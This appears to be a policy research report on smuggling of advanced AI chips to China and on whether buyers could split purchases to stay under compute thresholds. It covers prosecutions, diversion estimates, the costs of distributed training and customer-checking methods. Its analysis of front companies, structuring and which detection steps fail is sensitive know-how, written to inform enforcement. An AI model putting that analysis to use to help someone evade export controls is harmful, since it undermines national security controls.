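Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection. EconoTimes reports that on 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, a camera recorded Sun and others changing the serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Inspectors could not have detected the deception by counting the machines and reading their labels, because the replicas were present and carried the expected labels.

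Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026). The article dates the start of the alleged scheme to about October 2023. Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

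On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaced an earlier one and added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his own companies as a front to hide that his server orders were for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and for customers in China. Some of Megaspeed's customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao and Chang are fugitives, and Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants.

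The allegations about Shao point to a weakness in beneficial ownership checks. If he owned the companies that placed the orders, a seller who traced their ownership would have found Shao but no sign of Megaspeed. Janford's owners were also allegedly the people running the scheme. In both cases, the hidden link was an agreement to buy for someone else, which company registers do not record.

### Why these buyers had no number to stay under

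| Case | Period | Amount alleged | Declared buyer or user | Alleged real customer | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | September 2023 to November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, two further shipments stopped | Janford Realtor | Buyers in China | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Houston | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | Hao Global, with false recipients on the papers | Buyers in China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; Gong and Yuan charged |
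| Los Angeles | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300 million | Earthmade, with false end users on the papers | The Chinese government | Lui charged in September 2026 |
| Atlanta | From May 2023 | Millions of dollars | A company in Thailand | Buyers in China | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| New York | October 2023 to 2025 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Company-1; Shao's companies | Megaspeed and customers in China | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw awaits trial; Chang and Shao are fugitives |

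Some of these entries may be out of date. EconoTimes reports guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence across five prosecutions, but does not link all of them to specific cases.

Splitting an order would have gained these buyers nothing. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to China, whether they were sending one or ten thousand. Shipments to Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence in any quantity. The rule depended on the destination, so the useful lie was about the destination or the end user. The 400 A100s in the Tampa case come to only

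400 × 4,992 ≈ 2.0 million TPP,

a sixth of the November 2026 threshold, yet the defendants face up to 20 years in prison for each export violation.

Some schemes used several buyers. The Tampa group allegedly ordered through two US companies, and Gong's associates used various straw purchasers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, cites press interviews with Chinese chip sellers, most of whom said they worked with several distributors and used shell companies abroad. Spreading orders this way could keep each one small enough to avoid a seller's attention, even without a legal threshold. But the alleged purpose in the prosecuted cases was to hide the customer. The New York defendants apparently saw little need to keep orders small, since they put $2.5 billion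 through a single buyer.

The November 2026 rule gives some buyers a threshold to stay under for the first time. It also requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the main transit countries in these cases. Anyone who can recruit front companies to hide a customer could also use them to split a purchase. Whether buyers will do so is unknown, and court cases may take years to show it. Lui's indictment, for example, came in September 2026, about two years after the last transactions it describes.

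### What exposed the schemes

When prosecutors announced the Tampa, Houston and first New York charges, they did not say what had originally drawn investigators' attention. They described evidence that others might have noticed earlier, but investigators may have found some of it only after they had a suspect.

Payments left evidence in several cases. Janford and Hao Global received money from China for chips that were supposedly going elsewhere. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, according to the indictment. Shipping companies don't normally pay for the goods they carry, so a bank that knew what these businesses did had grounds to question the payments. The chip supplier may not have seen them.

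Janford's name was another warning sign. In FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, the US attorney asked why a Tampa realty company was sending chips to Malaysia and Thailand. A supplier or freight company could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the customer's name with the order. That check would be much less useful against Earthmade, which sold servers.

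Authorities also stopped two of the four Tampa shipments and detained a shipment connected to Yuan. This suggests that investigators had prior information or that the shipments looked suspicious, but prosecutors did not specify which. In the Earthmade case, the clearest known disclosure is the co-conspirator's admission to the Malaysian official, though it is unclear when US investigators learned of it.

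In December 2026, the US attorney general said that the Justice Department had been investigating the New York case for more than a year. If so, the investigation was already under way when the dummy servers were prepared for the Commerce Department's inspection on 18 December 2025, and that inspection did not start it, although the recording gave prosecutors vivid evidence of concealment. Super Micro's August audit came early enough to have played a part, but no public evidence shows that it did.

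No investigator is known to have uncovered any of these schemes by adding up separate purchases, and there was little reason to try because the rules set no relevant threshold for total purchases.

### Nvidia's view of its responsibility

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that diversion was difficult for the company to control. Under oath, he said it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list because, Huang said, Megaspeed would not open some boxes. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part in the alleged scheme. Huang has acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which has added to questions about how much he knew.

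Grunewald and Fist had already made the opposing case in 2025, arguing that chip companies have the money and the central position in the supply chain to collect detailed information on smuggling, but little legal reason to do it. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew of a violation, but has reportedly been reluctant to. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk with minimal checks and remain unaware of where its chips end up. In December 2024, staff of a US Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS treat a violation as "knowing" if a company had failed to investigate clear warning signs.

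The New York allegations partly support both sides. Super Micro put Nvidia's chips into servers and sold them to Company-1, which allegedly passed them to customers in China. The final users were three sales away from Nvidia, as Huang suggested, but two of the alleged organisers worked for Super Micro, only one sale away. Nvidia could have required its direct customers to report who received their largest orders, though a report based on Super Micro's falsified records would have named Company-1.

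The Atlanta case suggests that Nvidia's checks can work when they cover a suspicious buyer. It is weaker evidence that they work for resale, where the person Nvidia checks may be honest and someone else diverts the chips later. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would create a compliance position reporting to Huang and the board.

### Estimates of total diversion

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their probabilistic model extrapolates from known cases and accounts for uncertainty in the reports. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, but the estimates range from 1 to 40 percent.

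The underlying evidence came largely from journalists. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including one order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million and another worth $103 million. Singapore had arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. Separately, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers could exaggerate their stock, and several could advertise the same chips.

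The estimate is best read as a wide range. Grunewald and Fist write elsewhere in the paper that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000. In October 2023, they had forecast a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Their later median is about 11 times as high, mainly because journalists had by then reported much larger deals.

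The prosecutions provide a newer but much narrower figure. In November 2026, Dennis added up about $974 million across the Tampa, Houston, Los Angeles and New York cases. The sum mixes different quantities, since the Tampa figure is for payments received and the Houston figure includes attempted exports. At $50,000 per chip, the price implied by the order for 2,400 H100s, it would be roughly

$974 million ÷ $50,000 ≈ 19,500 chips.

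That total counts only $510 million of Company-1's purchases. If all $2.5 billion worth went to China, the total would be about $2.96 billion, or 59,000 chips at the same price. That is still less than half the median estimate for 2024, even though the cases cover conduct from 2023 to 2025. The chip count is also uncertain because it assumes a single price per chip, while the cases involve several models and complete servers.

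Cases in other countries would add to the total. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's newer B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes. At eight chips per server, those 74 servers would hold 592 chips.

### Why prosecuted cases are a biased sample

Court cases overrepresent schemes that US investigators could reach. All but one of the Tampa, Houston and Los Angeles defendants lived in the United States, and they mostly bought through companies there, which left records and property within reach of US courts. According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limited its investigations inside China. A scheme run entirely by foreign companies, using chips already outside the United States,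 would be harder to investigate, and its organisers would be harder to arrest.

Prosecutors also need evidence of intent. False labels, invented end users and replica servers are strong evidence because they are hard to explain innocently. A buyer who used a plausible company and gave few written instructions might leave too little evidence for a criminal charge. The court record may therefore make smugglers look more reckless than they usually are. The record also reflects enforcement priorities, since an agency with few investigators has reason to concentrate on large cases or ones where it already has a cooperative witness.

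The bias would be especially strong for split purchases. Each piece is meant to look ordinary, so an investigator who finds one may have no reason to look for the others. Even a successful prosecution might cover only the pieces that investigators could prove, so a large split purchase could appear in court as a single small one.

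## What it costs to train a model on scattered hardware

A buyer who splits a purchase can avoid a conspicuous single site only if the scattered chips can still train one model together. Ordinary internet links used to be far too slow for this. Newer training methods make it possible by communicating much less often, but they are less efficient, and the loss depends heavily on how many sites the chips are split across.

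### Training over slow links

In ordinary training, all the copies of a model exchange and combine their adjustments after every step. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, calculates that each exchange would take about eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) over home broadband with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training needs around 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

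The best-known way around this is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then share the total change each has made, average the changes and start again from the result. According to Epoch AI, this can cut traffic by a factor of 500 with a small loss of performance. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the idea comes from federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train a shared model without handing over their data. The drawback, according to the same paper, is that the longer the copies train separately, the more they differ and the less useful their average becomes.

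Sites can also compress what they send, for example by transmitting only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later exchange. Another approach divides the model itself among the sites, so very small machines can take part because none has to hold all of it. Pluralis, a company that develops such methods, trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. But dividing the model requires sites to exchange intermediate results within every training step, which is much harder over slow links.

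### One coordinator or many volunteers

People often use "distributed" and "decentralised" training interchangeably, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish them by who is in charge. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates hardware at several sites far apart. In decentralised training, a community contributes the hardware and nobody has overall control. No project had fully achieved this when the paper was written.

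Large companies already use distributed training, mainly because enough electricity is hard to get in one place. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though neither company has said how far apart its data centres were. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links that existing data centres could obtain fairly easily. In its experiments, models trained this way performed as well as conventionally trained ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a network of large data centres drawing ten gigawatts, which would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

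A buyer that secretly splits a purchase would be doing distributed training, since one organisation controls every piece. Unlike volunteer projects, it would not have to guard against sabotage by strangers. But if it used many small sites on ordinary connections, it would face the same technical problems as those projects, so their results are relevant too.

Kryś and colleagues conclude that the new methods make it much more feasible to split a run into parallel pieces, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. They also stress that the methods do not reduce the amount of computing power a developer needs and, if anything, increase it.

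The extra computing power needed to train on scattered hardware depends on the number of sites. In published experiments with DiLoCo, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. Epoch AI extrapolates this to 10,000 sites and gets a factor of about six, though it calls the extrapolation naive.

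The penalty is small when the hardware is split into a few large pieces. In the earlier example, 2,100 H100s are split into three lots of 700, each below the November 2026 threshold. By interpolation from the same experiments, three sites would need about 1.24 times as many operations as one, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 175 days instead of 140. A threshold at that level therefore does little to deter splitting on technical grounds, provided the sites have decent links.

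### Rahman's cost estimates

Rahman examines a much harder case, in which every site has ordinary broadband and stays below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and the developer is willing to train for up to 740 days. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also wrote the draft treaty.

The central formula is

useful compute = raw compute × η,

where raw compute is the number of operations the chips perform in training and η (the Greek letter eta) is an efficiency factor between 0 and 1. Useful compute is the amount that a single cluster would need to get the same result from the same kind of run. The efficiency factor is itself a product:

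η = η(rare exchange) × η(compression) × η(many copies) × η(divided model).

Exchanging results infrequently reduces efficiency by 2 to 10 percent in the cases Rahman models, and compressing them reduces it by about 1 percent. The last factor applies only when the model is divided among sites. The biggest loss usually comes from training many copies of the model, each of which learns from different text and changes in a slightly different direction. That factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.

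One of Rahman's cases matches the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. Its efficiency is 0.1524, so the raw total is

(3.8 × 10²⁵) ÷ 0.1524 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

or about 6.6 times the useful amount.

The table gives Rahman's lowest cost estimates for this case and for the three legal or proposed thresholds. Raw compute is the useful compute divided by the efficiency factor. The last column includes a further adjustment for model quality.

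| Target | Hardware cost | Raw compute (FLOP) | Useful compute (FLOP) | Adjusted for quality (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, draft treaty | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵, EU AI Act | $31 million | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, Llama 3.1 405B | $441 million | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶, California SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

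The costs cover chips, servers and networking equipment, but not electricity, buildings or staff. Rahman estimates that, at the EU threshold, scattered hardware costs about three times as much as a single cluster. That is expensive but not prohibitive, since the Houston smuggling case involved at least $160 million worth of chips, about five times the $31 million in the table.

The next tenfold increase, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, multiplies the cost by more than 120. The efficiency factor is about the same in both cases, so it can't explain the jump. Rahman's figures imply that in the $3.8 billion case the chips run at a small fraction of their full speed, presumably because they spend most of their time waiting for data from other sites.

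The legal thresholds, however, are based on the number of operations, regardless of efficiency. The $441 million run performs 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so it would exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶. Rahman's $3.8 billion, by contrast, is the price of a run as productive as 10²⁶ FLOP in a single cluster. A developer using scattered hardware would therefore cross the legal threshold sooner, and with a weaker model, than a developer with one data centre.

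### What the money buys

The quality adjustment reflects the limited memory at each site. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla worked out the best way to divide a given amount of training compute between a larger model and more text. A small site can't hold a large model, so a developer with many small sites has to train a smaller model on more text than is best for the compute used, and the model keeps improving but does so slowly.

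In the top case, the adjustment leaves only about a fifth of the useful compute. The developer would spend $3.8 billion on hardware and get a model about as good as one from a well-planned conventional run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The $31 million run passes the EU threshold, but its model is only as good as one from a conventional run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

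Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh when the imbalance is moderate. Developers often train small models for longer than the Chinchilla study recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. But the imbalance in the top case is 51 times the recommended level, which is too large to call moderate.

### How far the estimates go beyond the evidence

The 740-day limit rests on Rahman's assumption that the draft treaty has slowed AI progress enough for a two-year run to be worthwhile. Rahman calculates that the limit would be about four and a half months at current rates of progress. The EU and Californian thresholds apply under current conditions, so the shorter limit is arguably the right one for them.

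It makes scattered training far more expensive. If output is proportional to time, the hardware in the $441 million case would produce only about

3.8 × 10²⁵ × (137 ÷ 740) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

of useful compute in four and a half months. Reaching 10²⁵ in that time would cost more than $441 million, compared with $31 million over two years. A developer that doesn't mind ending up with an outdated model could of course take longer.

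Six-month runs would still far exceed the treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ operations but fall short of California's 10²⁶, although Rahman writes that they would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins. In six months, even the $3.8 billion case would yield only about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations of useful compute, and its raw operations would also total less than 10²⁶.

The efficiency factors are also uncertain. Rahman fitted them to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the broad finding robust but the precise values very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. More cautious assumptions can cut the quality-adjusted result by about half in runs that divide the model among sites.

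Epoch AI's extrapolation is more optimistic: it implies a penalty of about 3.5 for several hundred sites, compared with Rahman's 6.6 in the Llama case. But both rely on the same set of DiLoCo experiments, so an error in those experiments would affect both estimates. Rahman also assumes that the developer can find tens of trillions of words and word pieces of good text without repeating any, which would be difficult for a secret project. On the other hand, the methods are improving quickly.

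### The largest real run

The largest run that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's. Volunteers trained the model, which has 72 billion parameters, over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part overall. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. In an earlier project, INTELLECT-1, the figure was about 82 percent with a much smaller model.

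This is good evidence that slow links need not leave chips idle, but weaker evidence of how much training this way reduces the model's quality. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests, including WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, where it scored 75.9 percent and Llama 2 scored 80.4. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and training data and methods have improved since. Measuring the reduction in quality directly would require training a second model on the same data in a single cluster, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are not fully controlled. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, described the result as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, but a little old-fashioned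 in 2026.

Nor does the run test the treaty's limit. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, which come to

8 × 36,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 18 H100-equivalents,

slightly more than the 16 allowed. Twenty such participants would have about 5.8 million TPP between them, less than half the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Someone who wanted to repeat the run could rent all the hardware from one data centre without reaching that threshold.

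No larger run over ordinary internet links has come to light since Rahman's paper appeared in May 2026, though two projects went further in other ways. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a test in which the company Macrocosmos trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 chips in five US data centres, at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place. It stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is

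6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

less than a seven-hundredth of the Covenant run. The test showed that a large model can be divided over the internet, but not that a developer can finish training one that way.

The other project avoided linking the sites. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day contest in which participants separately trained new versions of the current best model. Any version that beat that model became the new starting point. The final model has 8.6 billion parameters and scored higher on average than Covenant-72B over 11 tests. Slow connections hardly mattered because participants only had to pass on a finished version. But each participant needed enough hardware to train the whole model alone, and much of the computing was wasted because only 203 of 2,163 challenges to the current best model succeeded. A single developer could avoid some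 of that waste by running the stages in sequence, but would lose the speed of using all its hardware at once.

Public projects could still grow quickly. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest had grown 20-fold a year since 2020. If growth continued at that rate from Covenant-72B, the largest project would pass the EU threshold around March 2027. Epoch AI thinks that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible but that volunteer networks are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A rich company or a government could buy enough.

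### A threshold on memory

Rahman proposes adding a second limit to the draft treaty. A site would need registering if its chips exceeded either 16 H100-equivalents in speed or 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of high-speed memory, which is what 16 H100s have:

16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB.

Some chips have far more memory for their speed than the H100. A site using them can stay below the speed limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s, so it can hold a larger model and avoid much of the quality penalty. Under the proposal, the largest model that fits at one unregistered site would fall from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Rahman estimates that a developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost roughly 50 percent more.

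A 50 percent increase would raise the cost from $31 million to about $46 million, which would hardly stop a developer that could already afford $31 million. The additional sites matter more, because each needs premises, deliveries and people who might talk. Under the same simple model used for front companies, with a 2 percent chance of exposure per site, going from 20 sites to 100 would raise the chance that at least one is discovered from 33 to 87 percent, though this again overstates the increase.

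Rahman expects little burden on ordinary users, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory. But by the paper's figures, chips of the B200's generation have about 192 GB each, so a server with eight of them has about 1,536 GB. A single such server would exceed the memory limit, although it would already exceed the speed limit.

### Running a finished model

Splitting hardware across sites is much less of a disadvantage when the buyer wants to run an existing model than when they want to train one. Each site can hold a complete copy of the model and answer its own users without exchanging results with the others. A company with 700 H100s at each of three sites can serve about as many users as a company with 2,100 at one.

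A model too large for any one site can run split across several sites. BigScience's *Petals* software lets volunteers each load part of a model and run it together over the internet, with models of up to 405 billion parameters. It runs a 70-billion-parameter model at up to six tokens per second, which is slow but fast enough for a chatbot.

Parts of model development are equally easy to spread out. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, the model attempts many problems and then learns from its better answers. Generating the attempts only requires running the model, and scattered machines can do this with a slightly outdated copy. Epoch AI reports that in INTELLECT-2, a project of this kind with more than 800 machines, generating the attempts took four times as much computing power as training.

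Hardware thresholds such as the one in the November 2026 rule apply whether the chips are used to train models or to run them. A buyer who only wants to run models can divide the hardware among unconnected sites with almost none of the losses that Rahman calculates.

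## Checking customers and linking their purchases

Buyers who split their purchases may never bring the chips together in one conspicuous building, especially if they only want to run models. Sellers and officials then have to link the purchases using records of who bought what. This takes five steps, and each can fail.

| Step | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data on the buyer, its owners, the payer, the delivery address and the end user | Answers that the seller can check against documents | A front company gives a false but plausible answer |
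| Match records that point to one controller | A shared detail, such as an owner, payer or address | The companies share nothing visible, or strangers share an address |
| Add up the linked purchases over a set period | Quantities and dates from every seller | Each seller knows only its own sales, or the period ends between two purchases |
| Compare the sum with the threshold | A common unit and a rule on whose purchases count together | The rule lets each company count separately |
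| Investigate or report | Staff, and the power to demand more records | There are too many false leads, or the buyer is out of reach abroad |

Matching is the hardest step to automate. Companies registered in different countries have no common identification number, so a program has to compare names, addresses, telephone numbers, directors and bank accounts. A program that requires exact matches will miss a director whose Chinese name is spelled two ways in English, but one that allows near matches will link more unrelated customers. A shared bank account is stronger evidence than a shared address, because hundreds of unrelated companies can register at the office of one formation agent (a firm that sets up companies for clients), but few share a bank account.

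A buyer may also avoid using the same detail for all of its companies, so the program has to follow indirect links. If company A shares a director with B, and B shares an address with C, the program puts all three in one group. This can expose a careful buyer, but a single wrong link can merge two groups of honest companies.

### An example with three companies

Suppose the AI Diffusion Rule's limit of 26.9 million TPP a year were still in force and applied to all companies under one controller. (The actual rule counted each ultimate consignee separately.) Three companies with the same hidden owner each buy 1,000 H100s from a different distributor. Each purchase comes to

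1,000 × 15,824 = 15,824,000 TPP,

or 59 percent of the limit. Together they come to about 47.5 million, well over it.

If an investigator links only two of the companies, the total is 31.6 million, which is still over the limit. Missing the third company makes the acquisition look smaller but doesn't hide it. When the orders are smaller, the investigator has to link more companies to reach the limit. If the same owner used six companies to buy 500 chips each, three linked companies would total only 23.7 million, and the investigator would need to link four.

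The table shows how likely the investigator is to link enough companies, assuming an equal and independent chance of tracing each one to the owner.

| Companies | Chips each | Companies to trace | Success if the chance is 50 percent each | Success if it is 80 percent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 6 | 500 | 4 | 34% | 90% |
| 15 | 200 | 9 | 30% | 98% |

The investigator has to trace companies holding about 57 percent of the chips. If the chance of tracing each company is well above 57 percent, splitting the order among many companies eventually works against the buyer. If the chance is below 57 percent, using more companies helps the buyer. Small orders probably attract less scrutiny, so the chance of tracing each company is likely to fall as the number of companies rises, and the 98 percent figure is too optimistic.

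Wrong links cause the opposite problem. Suppose the three buyers are unrelated start-ups that used the same formation agent. A program that matches addresses would again report 47.5 million TPP, and three honest customers might have their orders delayed. A smaller mistake can have the same effect. Two sister companies with 800 chips each have a combined 25.3 million TPP, which is within the limit. If the program wrongly adds a stranger's 300 chips, the total rises to 30.1 million, which is over the limit.

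The number of possible wrong links grows much faster than the number of buyers. A thousand buyers form 499,500 pairs, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 500 wrong links. Most would do no harm if the buyers were small, because their combined purchases would stay under the threshold, but a lower threshold would remove some of that protection.

The counting period also matters. The Diffusion Rule's count restarted each January, whereas a rolling 12-month count would combine a December order with one placed the following January.

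If the law counts the companies separately, even a correct total of their purchases is only a lead. An official would still need evidence of intent, such as messages, contracts or payments from a common source.

### Know-your-customer checks by cloud providers

A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires a seller to establish who a customer is and what the purchase is for. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal, the most detailed plan for such checks, would require cloud providers to run one on any customer whose use passes a set number of FLOP, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4.

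The provider would collect the company's proof of incorporation, tax number, registered address and list of directors. For each beneficial owner, it would record the name and any aliases, date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. Customers would also explain the purpose of the work and name anyone renting the computing power from them. The provider would check the answers against official registers and report customers who fit a high-risk profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear.

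The owners' identity numbers would be the most useful data for detecting a split. They don't vary in spelling, and the same number behind two accounts is strong evidence that the accounts are connected. Egan and Heim expected customers to have this information ready because their banks already ask for it. They were less confident about the customer's stated purpose, which a provider can't easily verify without looking at the customer's work.

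A provider would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cut off anyone who reached the threshold without passing the checks. A customer could avoid these warnings fairly easily by splitting purchases. If a project needs 1.2 times the threshold and is split evenly among three providers, it uses only 40 percent of the threshold at each, so none would receive even the first warning. Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for detecting when one customer is behind several of its accounts. They thought providers probably did this already to enforce their own terms. Providers would have to share information to find a customer's accounts at other companies.

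Later that year, Heim and Egan (2023) proposed two additions in a comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. First, providers would share information about customers approaching the threshold. This wouldn't catch the three-way split above unless "approaching" began below 40 percent. Second, providers would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing power they had contracted to each region, including to small customers. A sudden rise in small Chinese contracts might indicate structuring, but it could equally mean that Chinese companies were sending routine work abroad to free their own chips for training. Regional totals also can't show which customers are linked.

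Heim and Egan wrote that renting more than 512 AI chips usually involved negotiating with the provider, because chips were scarce. A buyer who splits a purchase across several accounts, each below that level, might never speak to a salesperson. The 512-chip figure dates from 2023 and depends on supply.

For enforcement, Egan and Heim suggested rewards for employees who report violations and spot checks by a government team. They thought the spot checks would be practical because so few customers would be large enough to matter. Neither of their papers includes a trial on real or simulated customers, so the accuracy of the checks is unknown.

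### The 2024 proposal and its fate

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed much broader customer checks in January 2024. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

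When BIS asked for comments in 2021, it learned that cloud companies collected no standard set of information from customers, though they normally required an email address and a means of payment. The proposal would have required them to collect the names of beneficial owners too. According to the National Law Review, the proposal defined a beneficial owner as anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it.

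Some commenters in 2021 predicted that skilled hackers would get around identity checks. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposed definition of a cloud provider ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information. It also wanted clearer standards for an acceptable checking programme.

The proposal had two weaknesses in detecting split purchases. It covered only foreign customers, so a front company formed in Florida, like the one in the Tampa smuggling case, could have avoided the identity check. It also required a provider to report only what it knew, so a customer could have divided a training run among several providers without any of them knowing that the whole run was large enough to report.

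AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy of the text from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate order that he had signed in January 2021.

Customer checks have since returned through export controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering licences to export some older AI chips to China case by case. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) lists know-your-customer procedures among the conditions, along with limits on remote use by customers from places such as Iran and Russia. The November 2026 rule then added a duty to investigate who owns or controls a customer.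 But BIS directed that rule at overseas data centres, so it appears to leave out much of the US cloud market that the 2024 proposal would have covered.

### Red flags for sellers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) gives chip sellers 11 red flags and seven recommended checks meant to stop chips from reaching China. None of the red flags concerns a customer who keeps orders small or several customers whose orders add up to a large total, but some could still help detect split purchases.

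The most useful warning signs concern addresses. BIS warns sellers about an end user whose address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company, and about customers who share an address with a company on a US restricted list. BIS doesn't suggest it, but a seller could extend the second check by comparing each new customer's address with those of its other customers. This would take little effort and would catch careless front companies.

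BIS also tells sellers to look at when a customer was incorporated. In a California case from August 2025, prosecutors said that ALX Solutions was formed 20 days after the chips it exported began to require a licence. Several young companies formed within days of each other would deserve a closer look, but a recent founding date alone is much weaker evidence. One red flag applies to any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, which includes every AI company founded since.

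Another red flag is a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips. BIS recommends getting a written statement from the data centre that the end user is allowed to operate there, and ideally sending someone to visit. These checks could reveal a split purchase that doesn't show up in the ownership records. If three supposedly unrelated buyers name the same building, its operator should know about all three, and their suppliers could find out by asking the operator.

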